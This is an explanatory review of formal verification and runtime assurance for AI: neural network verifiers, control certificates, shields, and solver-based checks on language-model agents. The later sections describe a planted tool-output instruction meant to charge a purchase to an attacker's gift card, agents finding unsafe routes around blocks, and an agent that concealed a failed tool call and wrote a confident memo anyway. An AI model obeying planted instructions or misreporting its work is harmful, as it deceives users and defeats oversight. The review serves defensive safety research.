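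This is an example of a simple model that could be sound, and it resembles the restricted questions Yampolskiy and Fox proposed. But nobody knows a safe value for *N*, and the reader pointed out that an AI could send extra bits through the time it takes to answer. The approach also works only for questions with a single provable answer. Power grids, one of the uses Ammann recommends, largely avoid the problem because the combined demand of a million households is much easier to predict than one person's.

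### Learned models with proved error limits

Since 2025, researchers have built some learned world models that support guarantees, mostly for robots and other control systems. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, started with a system whose rules of motion they treated as unknown. If a verifier divides each of a system's 26 variables into ten bands, it gets 10²⁶ combinations, which is far too many to search. Their method compresses the variables first:

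1. Collect examples of the system's state and the state that follows.
2. Train a neural network to describe each state with fewer numbers.
3. Learn how these short descriptions change. Different states can share a description and then move apart, so the model predicts a set of possible next descriptions.
4. Calculate a limit on the prediction error and enlarge the sets to allow for it.
5. Divide the short descriptions into regions, list every possible move between regions, and search for starting points from which the system always reaches its goal safely.

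Reed and colleagues proved that results for the compressed model also hold for the original system, so the model is a sound abstraction. They demonstrated the method on several systems, including a 26-variable system controlled by a neural network. The proof assumes that the system has no random noise, that every variable is observable, and that the unknown rules are smooth, with a known limit on how sharply they can vary. The examples alone cannot establish that limit, because the system might behave very differently between two of them.

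In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that plans a robot's actions from camera images. It learns to predict how a compressed version of the image will change after each action, then plans so that a range of possible futures stays safe, not just the most likely one. They tested it in simulation and on real robots, with tasks that included navigation, picking things up and handling deformable objects. In one task, the robot had to keep a cube within a height limit. The system was safer and reached its goals more often than the methods they compared it with.

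They set the width of the range using conformal prediction, which turns a record of past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose the designers accept a 10 per cent chance of failure over ten steps, which allows 1 per cent for each step. They record 999 prediction errors, adjust them for how hard each situation is to predict, and sort them by size. The next error will be no larger than the 990th with probability at least 99 per cent. With only 50 recorded errors, the method gives no limit. For 1,000 steps with a total failure chance of 1 per cent, the designers would need at least 99,999 recorded errors.

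This method does not require errors at different steps to be independent, but it assumes that errors during use resemble the recorded ones. Nath and colleagues make this assumption more plausible, but do not prove it, by recording errors from varied starting points and goals and keeping the planner to familiar situations. Their planner also relies on a second network to recognise unsafe states. They trained this network on images labelled using a simulator's known rules, so it would have no training data for harms that nobody can label.

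*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also combines a learned model with conformal prediction, and trains the model to be most accurate about the variables that matter most for safety. For a drone near the ground, height might matter more than sideways position. This training may make the model less accurate overall, so the system may do its job less well.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse delivery robot that trains mainly in one corridor, then finds a shortcut that looks faster. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because it has no data about the forklifts there. Delgrange wants the verifier to track where the model is reliable and to mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data. Existing methods mostly assume an accurate model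 of the dangers, require fully known dynamics, or fail to scale to large problems.

Delgrange also proposes that when a robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model should write a new world model as a short program. A verifier would check the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise it. This is a research agenda, not a working system. The verifier could find contradictions in the program, but the robot would still have to observe the corridor to find out whether the program described it accurately.

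## Certificates for neural networks

The third part of a guaranteed safe AI system is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on the same kind of scale they use for specifications and world models.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs whatever tests someone thinks of |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so people can compare systems |
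| 3 | Fills in test templates at random |
| 4 | Searches automatically for failures, using only the system's outputs |
| 5 | Does the same, but also looks at the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Does the same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has covered so far |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
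| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Levels 1 to 7 are kinds of testing. Nobody can calculate how much the tests have missed when they stop, so Dalrymple and colleagues say a strong guarantee needs level 8 or higher. Level 8 is still a weak guarantee against attackers. If a tester knows that 99.9 per cent of inputs are safe, a random input will probably be safe, but an attacker can search for the remaining 0.1 per cent. Level 10 is not essential for a formal proof, because people only need to understand the proof checker.

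### Proving something about a small network

Many neural networks consist mainly of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs 0. Here is a network with two of them:

*y* = ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − *x*)

Suppose *x* ranges from 0 to 1, and the specification is that *y* never exceeds 0.6. *y* is the distance between *x* and 0.5, so it never exceeds 0.5. A verifier has to establish the limit from the formula.

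Tests can be enough for a proof here. If someone tries *x* = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the highest output is 0.5. Neither unit's output can change faster than *x* does, so *y* changes at most twice as fast as *x*. Every possible *x* is within 0.05 of a tested value, so the eleven tests prove that *y* is at most 0.5 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.6. But a network with 30 inputs would need 11³⁰ tests at the same spacing, or about 1.7 × 10³¹.

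**Exact solving** uses the fact that each unit is either on or off. If only the unit ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is on, then *y* = *x* − 0.5. If only the other unit is on, then *y* = 0.5 − *x*. In both cases, *y* is at most 0.5. The units are never both on, and they are both off only at *x* = 0.5, where *y* is 0. Checking these cases gives the true maximum, 0.5, but a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, though often not enough.

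**Interval bound propagation** sends a whole range of inputs through the network in one pass. Both *x* − 0.5 and 0.5 − *x* lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each unit's output is between 0 and 0.5, and *y* is at most 1. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the specification, because it allows for both units reaching 0.5 at once, which no value of *x* can cause.

**Branch-and-bound** splits the problem and computes the bounds again for each part. If *x* is between 0 and 0.5, the unit ReLU(*x* − 0.5) outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 0.5, so *y* is at most 0.5. The same argument works for the other half, which completes the proof. A bad split makes the proof take longer. Splitting at 0.3, for example, would give an interval bound of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 for the upper part, and the verifier would have to split that part again.

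**Linear bound propagation** replaces the ranges with straight lines. For *x* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is at most 0.5*x*, and ReLU(0.5 − *x*) is at most 0.5(1 − *x*). These bounds add up to 0.5 for every *x*, so they prove the specification without splitting. They are tighter than the intervals because they preserve information about how each unit depends on *x*. In a deeper network, though, slack from the linear bounds accumulates across layers, so good verifiers combine them with branch-and-bound.

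### The 2026 competition

Researchers have held a competition for neural network verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers did on 3,373 problems involving 467 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A verifier can solve it by proving the condition or by finding a counterexample.

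The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and branch-and-bound, plus an exact solver for smaller networks. It solved 3,164 problems (94 per cent), giving 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems came from one set of very small networks that classify sentences. Without that set, its success rate was 91 per cent. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

| Network's task | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
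|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Advise aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Choose settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 99% |
| Classify images, using small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Classify images into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
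| Classify large images (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest network had about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every problem about it. Difficulty also depends on the network's design and training, and on how much the inputs can vary. In some of the problems about the largest network, only one pixel could change.

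The competition also showed that verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Other mistakes may have gone unnoticed. A program called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems about transformers, 77 more than the winner. It may be unusually good at transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The results don't show which, because a program loses points for a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample, and the designers of this set had already removed most problems whose counterexamples were easy to find. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require proofs that others can check.

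Rounding is another problem. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer running it rounds numbers, so the real output can differ slightly from the one in the proof.

The second-place program, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no known mistakes. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The competition's networks are still tiny compared with language models. The largest is slightly bigger than the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has 124 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as the competition's largest network. Language models are also transformers, and the competition's transformers had only two or three layers.

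*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to verify the whole of the smallest GPT-2 by showing that small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt would not change the model's next word. The method relies on a safety factor. At one size of change (0.002), it certified 40 per cent of 50 samples with a factor of 2, and 54 per cent with a factor of 1.5. The factor of 2 was large enough to eliminate the false certificates that the researchers had observed. This is good evidence about GPT-2, but it is not a sound proof, because nobody has shown that a factor of 2 is always enough.

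### What local robustness means for safety

Many of the competition's problems are about local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the network's answer. For an image *x*₀ and a limit ε, the condition is

for every image *x* in which each pixel value is within ε of its value in *x*₀, label(*x*) = label(*x*₀).

In the transformer problems, ε is 1/255 of the full brightness range, which is too small for people to notice. A proof therefore rules out one kind of attack, in which someone fools the network with invisible changes.

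The proof covers only one image and does not cover larger changes, such as snow on a road sign. In one set of problems, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a real one would move between two pictures. Robustness also does not imply accuracy, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust.

Designers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network labels 84 per cent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 per cent stay correct under changes of up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57 and 35 per cent.

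A small change to a sentence is harder to define. For the chatbot problems, researchers took sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and generated many rephrasings. A language model turned each version into a list of numbers, and the researchers drew a box around the results. The verifier has to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. But a new rephrasing could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence. An attacker could also write a completely different prompt.

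Some of the other problems are closer to what a designer wants to know. In the aircraft problems, the verifier checks whether the network's advice is right for a whole range of positions and speeds. In the power-grid problems, demand varies around a known case, and the verifier checks that the network's settings never violate the grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance. Ammann recommends formal guarantees for this sort of application. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems.

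### Certificates for controllers

A controller acts repeatedly, so a proof about one output does not show that a whole run is safe. Engineers can prove this with a barrier function, which gives each state of the system a number *B* such that

- *B* is 0 or less in every starting state,
- *B* is above 0 in every unsafe state, and
- if *B* is 0 or less now, it is still 0 or less after the next step.

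The system then never reaches an unsafe state. Suppose the nursery gets a heater with adjustable power, and *x* is the difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees. Every ten minutes the controller halves the difference, but sunshine or a draught can add or remove up to one degree:

*x*′ = *x*/2 + *w*, where *w* is between −1 and 1

The room starts between 17 and 23 degrees and must stay in that range. The function *B* = |*x*| − 3 meets all three conditions. If the room is at most 3 degrees from the target now, it will be at most 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 degrees away after the next step.

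A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at its target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step until the system gets there. Without the sunshine and draughts, *V* = *x*² is a Lyapunov function for the nursery, because each step divides it by four.

For systems that involve chance, there is a similar tool called a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises. Suppose a robot works near the top of a staircase. At each step, it moves one metre away from the edge with probability 2/3 and one metre closer with probability 1/3. If *d* is its distance from the edge in metres, let *V* = (1/2)^*d*. The expected value after the next step is

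2/3 × (1/2)^(*d*+1) + 1/3 × (1/2)^(*d*−1) = (1/3 + 2/3) × (1/2)^*d* = *V*

*V* is 1 at the edge and never negative, so its average at any later time is at least the probability that the robot has already fallen. The average never rises above its starting value, so a robot that starts 10 metres from the edge falls with probability at most 1/1,024, however long it runs.

A designer can also divide a long task into stages and certify each one. If a robot completes the first stage safely with probability at least 0.95, and completes the second with probability at least 0.9 from wherever the first ends, it completes both with probability at least 0.855.

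### Learning the certificate

Functions like these are hard to find by hand for a complicated system. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to train neural networks to serve as certificates. The designer first writes the conditions a certificate must meet. A network learns to meet them on samples of the system's behaviour, and a solver then uses the full model of the system to check that they hold everywhere. The method also works for systems that involve chance, and it can produce a controller together with its certificate.

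The check is essential because trained certificates are often wrong. One set of problems in the competition consists of 12 learned safety certificates for control tasks. The best programs proved six valid and found counterexamples to the other six.

Another set concerns a learned Lyapunov function for a small drone. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the properties, even though the network has just 275 parameters. They solved all 80 problems, proving 68 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 12. The proofs apply to a simplified drone, because the designers replaced its equations of motion with a neural network trained to approximate them.

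Computer chips avoid this difficulty because their designs are exact descriptions. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, trained certificates for chip designs and properties written in temporal logic, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Their method first builds an automaton, a small machine that watches the chip for violations. It marks certain states so that any run that breaks the property would pass through marked states infinitely often. The certificate is a ranking function *V* that meets two conditions for every step from a state *s* to a state *s*′:

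- *V*(*s*′) ≤ *V*(*s*), and
- *V*(*s*′) < *V*(*s*) if *s* is marked.

*V* takes values that cannot keep falling forever, so no run can visit marked states infinitely often, and the property holds.

Suppose a chip answers a request when a counter reaches zero, and every state in which the request is still waiting is marked. If the counter goes down by 1 at each tick, its value can serve as *V*. If another signal can pause the counter, *V* stays the same during a pause and the second condition fails. It should fail, because the signal could pause the counter forever and leave the request unanswered.

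To find *V*, Giacobbe and colleagues run the chip at random and train a network on the steps they observe. At a marked state, each step adds a penalty of

max(0, *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*) + ε)

where ε is the smallest drop they will accept. If ε is 1 and *V* falls only from 5 to 4.7, for example, the penalty is 0.7. Once the total penalty is zero, a solver checks the two conditions for every possible step and returns any counterexample for more training. As with a proof checker, only the solver has to be trustworthy.

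They compared a prototype with established model checkers on 194 hardware problems. For time limits under five hours, it completed on average 11 per cent more problems than the leading commercial program, and 34 and 60 per cent more than two academic ones. It was faster than the commercial program on 75 per cent of the problems. The result is impressive for a simple prototype, and shows that neural networks can help produce proofs about other systems even when nobody can verify much about the networks themselves.

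### Combining certificates

Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to split a proof about a large system into parts. Each part gets a certificate that holds as long as the other parts stay within certain limits.

Suppose the nursery has an open door to a second room with the same kind of heater. The differences from 20 degrees in the two rooms are *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the weather now adds or removes at most half a degree:

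*x*₁′ = *x*₁/2 + *x*₂/4 + *w*, where *w* is between −0.5 and 0.5

If both rooms are within 3 degrees of the target now, the nursery will be within 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.75 degrees after the next step. The same calculation works for the other room. Each room's guarantee relies only on where both rooms were one step earlier, and both started within the limit, so the argument is not circular. If the door let three times as much heat through, the calculation would give 4.25 degrees and the proof would fail. Two rooms that were both 3 degrees too warm could then actually make each other warmer.

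Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, prove a general version of this rule. The whole system has a certificate if every part has one and the parts' guarantees, together with the assumptions about the outside world, imply everything that each part assumes. The rule covers step-by-step machines, systems with chance and partial information, and systems described by differential equations. For differential equations, they use a type of Lyapunov function that allows for limited disturbances. They also prove that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to the detailed system if the simplification is consistent with how the system behaves. ARIA funded their work, which is purely theoretical and leaves the software to future work.

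Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose treating a language model in a similar way, because verifiers cannot yet handle a whole model. For each block of layers, they would prove separately that inputs from one box lead to outputs in another. If each block's output box fits inside the next block's input box, the results combine into a guarantee about the whole model. So far the boxes don't fit together. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the input box they could handle was about five times too small.

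### Using explanations to shorten proofs

Understanding how a network works might make it easier to prove things about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this idea on small transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

If the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them would prove its exact accuracy. Suppose researchers discover that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and then copies it. They can check for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers that the larger one gets sufficiently more attention, and then check that the network copies correctly. This proof is much shorter, but it has to use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so the accuracy it guarantees is usually lower than the true accuracy.

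The researchers found that a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs, and that they could judge an explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy came to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can therefore test explanations obtained by any other method. This may be the main use of such proofs, since interpretability researchers have few strict tests of whether an explanation is right.

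The main obstacle is that small, patternless errors add up. Suppose 100 parts of a network each differ from the explanation by up to 0.01. A proof has to allow for all the errors being in the same direction and adding up to 1. If they were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total would typically be about 0.1. A large model has far more parts, so a worst-case bound could easily become useless. The experiments covered only single-layer transformers without multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that contain many of a language model's parameters. Even for these models, the researchers could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

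For larger models, the explanations are less reliable. Researchers usually explain a language model using a simpler replacement network whose units, called features, have meanings that people can read. Ladner and Althoff tested whether the same features stay active when a request is reworded. In one example, the most active features for a request were about cultivating a pathogen, but after a small paraphrase they were about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on them would have let the paraphrased request through. With one type of replacement network for GPT-2, changing a single word to a synonym reduced the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after the change to 0.27 (1 means the two sets are identical) in the worst layer.

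Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on how far a replacement network's output can differ from the output of the layer it replaces. Training one replacement network with verification in mind lowered the limit by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of its top 20 features could be proved to stay in the top 20 under the changes the researchers considered. Part of the problem is GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of the tests that swapped one word for a synonym.

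If people can explain a network completely, they may not need to verify it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the possibility of using interpretability tools to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code, then verifying that code and using it in place of the network. This would work for picking the largest number in a list, but nobody has a nearly complete explanation of a large language model.

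### Estimates without a proven limit

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that future work could replace worst-case assumptions with heuristic guarantees about typical cases. A heuristic argument uses a network's structure to estimate its behavior, treating quantities as independent until someone finds a connection between them.

Safety engineers already multiply failure rates in a similar way. If two detectors each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. But engineers are supposed to establish independence first, whereas someone making a heuristic argument assumes it and revises the estimate if the assumption turns out to be false.

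This can go wrong in the two-unit network. Suppose an alarm sounds when both units output more than 0.4, and every *x* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each unit exceeds 0.4 for a tenth of the inputs, so the heuristic estimate is that the alarm sounds 1 per cent of the time. But it never sounds, because one unit exceeds 0.4 only when *x* is above 0.9 and the other only when *x* is below 0.1. If the units were copies of each other, the alarm would sound 10 per cent of the time, and the same estimate would be ten times too low.

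A heuristic estimate can therefore be wrong in either direction, so it falls short of the sound limit that level 9 requires. It could still be useful for failures too rare to show up in tests, because multiplying small probabilities doesn't require observing a failure. But it is least reliable when a hidden connection makes several safeguards fail together, which is also how a planted backdoor could work.

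## Checking actions while a system runs

Verifiers cannot yet prove much about a large neural network, but engineers can put a simpler program between the network and the outside world. If they prove that this program blocks every unsafe action, the whole system is safe whatever the network does.

This method already protects pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers did not have to prove anything about the pilot, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how to use the same method when software that nobody can verify is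 in control.

### Main controller, monitor and backup controller

A common design is the Simplex architecture. The main controller, which can be a person or a neural network, performs the task. A monitor watches the system and the main controller's commands. A backup controller, usually simple enough to verify, only has to keep the system safe. If a command would put the system in a state where the backup could not keep it safe, a switch gives control to the backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority.

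Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex. Engineers also do not have to repeat it when they change the main controller, whereas a proof about a network's weights no longer applies once the network is retrained.

The wrapper must not interfere too often. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They asked test pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they felt uncomfortable. Based on the results, the designers set the system to step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

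### Stopping a car

Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, and the backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed *v* with deceleration *b* takes *v*²/(2*b*) metres, which is 400/10 = 40 metres here. If the brakes come on half a second late, the car travels another 10 metres first, so it needs 50 metres to stop.

A shield is a program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces unsafe ones. Suppose this shield checks a command every *t* = 0.5 seconds. A command to accelerate at *a* (negative for braking) moves the car *vt* + ½*at*² metres and changes its speed to *v* + *at*. The shield permits the command only if the car could still stop afterwards. If the lorry is *d* metres away, the rule is

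*d* ≥ *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*)

| Command at 20 m/s | Distance covered in half a second | Stopping distance afterwards | Total distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.25 m | 44.1 m | 54.35 m |
| Hold speed | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.375 m | 30.625 m | 40 m |

At 52 metres, the network may hold the car's speed but not accelerate. Half a second later the lorry is 42 metres away and holding speed is no longer allowed, so the shield brakes fully and the car stops 2 metres short of the lorry. A gentler shield picks the safe command closest to the network's, which at this point is to brake at about 4 m/s².

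The proof is by induction. If the car has room to stop now, every permitted command leaves it with room to stop half a second later, and full braking is always permitted. The car therefore never hits the lorry, whatever command the network outputs.

Suppose the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s². It needs 80 metres to stop, but the shield still applies the brakes only when the lorry is 42 metres away. Even under full braking, the car hits the lorry at √(400 − 2 × 2.5 × 42) ≈ 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. The proof is valid, but only for stronger braking than the car can achieve on ice.

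A runtime monitor watches a running system and reports when a specification or a modelling assumption fails. Here, it could detect that the car was slowing too gradually. That would be too late for this lorry, but the shield could use the lower braking rate from then on. The designer could instead assume that roads are always icy, but the car would then need 90 metres of clear road to hold its speed, even in dry weather.

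### Keeping a safe action available

A car moving toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. A shield therefore has to prevent states like this as well as collisions themselves.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the states to avoid by treating the problem as a game against the environment. The algorithm removes every unsafe state, then repeatedly removes any state in which every available action could lead to a removed state, until there are no more to remove. Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to lead to a remaining state, and the shield permits all such actions and no others.

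One example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off up to 1 litre a second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening the valve could therefore add up to 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing it could drain up to 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

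Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield never runs out of safe actions and that it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. However, if the environment does something that the model excludes, the algorithm counts the game as won, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

For complicated machines, it can be too hard to calculate all the safe states in advance. The backup controller can instead propose a complete plan that ends somewhere safe, such as parked at the roadside, and a program checks the plan before the next command is carried out. If the backup fails to find a new plan, the system follows the last one that passed. Because each plan is checked, the backup can be a neural network too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) used neural networks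 this way to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

### Shields during training

During reinforcement learning, an unprotected car may have to crash many times to learn not to. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. In a 9 × 9 grid it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps, and in a 15 × 9 grid it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only the robots without shields broke the rules, and those with shields tended to learn faster.
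- **A car driving round a block.** The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster.
- **Seaquest, an Atari submarine game.** The shield enforced two rules about when to surface, without changing how well the program played.
- **The water tank.** Programs with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

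So shields need not slow learning when someone can describe the dangers accurately. The experiments did not test inaccurate descriptions, and the grid-world shields used exact ones. A shield that replaces unsafe actions also has to stay on after training, because the learner never experiences the consequences of those actions and so may never learn that they are dangerous.

### What a monitor can detect

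A monitor can check only what has happened so far. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) gives it three possible outputs: the requirement is certain to hold, it is certain to fail, or neither is certain yet.

| Requirement | When a monitor can confirm it | When a monitor can report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi never collides | Never | At the first collision |
| The taxi eventually arrives | On arrival | Never |
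| Every request for a taxi eventually gets one | Never | Never |

Avoiding collisions is a safety property, while the other two requirements are liveness properties. For example, a passenger who has waited three hours may still get a taxi in the next minute. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) uses a requirement like the last one as an example of a property that nobody can usefully monitor. This matters for shields because one that keeps stopping a car from entering a busy junction may leave it waiting forever without breaking any safety rule, and a designer who wants to detect this has to set a deadline.

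A monitor can also miss a violation if its log lacks the evidence. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a 2026 study, concluded that the value of monitoring agents depends as much on what the log records as on what the specification language can express. For example, if the log does not show where text came from, no monitor can enforce a rule against obeying instructions from strangers.

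### Guarding a language model's actions

A language model can be the main controller too. It acts by calling tools, for example to issue a refund, and a program can check each call before it runs. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built such a checker in Lean for customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms. An authoring tool drafted rules from the written policies and people corrected them, producing 45 rules covering 43 tools. The researchers then proved that the checker allows a call only if the rules do. In one example, a tool's output contains a planted instruction to charge an exchange to an attacker's gift card. The checker blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the customer's account.

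They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without the checker, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records. With it, they made none, as the proof implies. When the checker explained its refusals, the agents completed 70.9 per cent of their tasks, compared with 72.7 per cent without the checker. A language model acting as judge still found breaches of the written policy in 6.5 per cent of conversations with the checker, down from 9.7 per cent without it. The judge may have been wrong about some of these, but the formal rules also cover only part of the written policy.

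In a separate test, the checker cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. It also cut the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because they were allowed to read records but not change them.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, one of which found an even worse trade-off. In that study, blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The reviewers rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak, so these trade-offs could be quite different in other settings. *Soteria* (2026) tries to reduce them by verifying a plan in advance, which gives a blocked agent a permitted way to continue.

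### FormalJudge

Developers often ask one language model to judge whether another has behaved well. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives part of that job to a solver. It examines a record of what an agent has already done, so unlike a shield, it does not block actions before they happen.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris with a budget of $800, and says that if they fly, the hotel booking must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and makes a $300 hotel booking that starts on 15 March.

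1. A language model breaks the request into simple questions, such as what the total cost is and when the flight arrives.
2. An ordinary program reads the answers from the record where it can, and a language model supplies the rest.
3. The system writes the requirements as formulas in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.
4. A solver checks the answers against the formulas. The cost passes, since 750 ≤ 800, but the dates fail.

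The solver proves only whether the answers satisfy the formulas, not whether the answers are true or whether the formulas express what the user meant.

Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with several ways of using a language model as a judge, on records from seven agents. The table shows each method's average accuracy over the agents. All the methods used Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model.

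| Test | What the judge has to detect | Language model alone | Language model writing Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe use of tools | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | Broken user requirements | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | Made-up results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

In one Deceivers case, the agent could not open a document about media ethics but wrote a confident memo about its contents. The language model on its own judged this honest, apparently because the memo was well written. FormalJudge classed it as deceptive because a tool had failed, the agent had given a full answer, and it had not mentioned the failure.

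The gains are large, but they are weaker evidence for formal proof than they look. For the first two tests, the answers treated as correct came from a vote of three language models, including Claude Opus 4.5. For Deceivers, the researchers knew the answers because they had broken the tools themselves, but FormalJudge's formula for a concealed tool failure is almost the same as the rule they used to label the deceptive cases. Once the answers to the questions are fixed, any program could check them with a short calculation, so much of the improvement may come from asking a language model small, well-chosen questions.

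### Translating ordinary language into logic

Zhou and colleagues trace most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to the language model's translations. Their Paris example contains a translation error that they do not mention. The user wanted the hotel to start on the day of arrival, but the formula only requires check-in to be no earlier than arrival. A hotel booked from 18 March would pass the check, even though it would leave the traveller without a room for the first two nights.

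Such errors are common. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report, language models correctly translated only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of descriptions into a formal planning language. Errors can also make a checker too strict. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a shop's instruction to "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation". The translation blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the only tools that could authenticate the user, so the agent would have had no permitted way to start.

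NOMOS caught that mistake automatically, by checking whether a rule blocks the tools needed to satisfy it. Other programs run different checks. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to search for sequences of actions on which the translated rules and a separate model of the tools disagree. *Tether* (2026) proves that a long policy always enforces a few short requirements that a person can review more easily, such as keeping secret data away from the agent.

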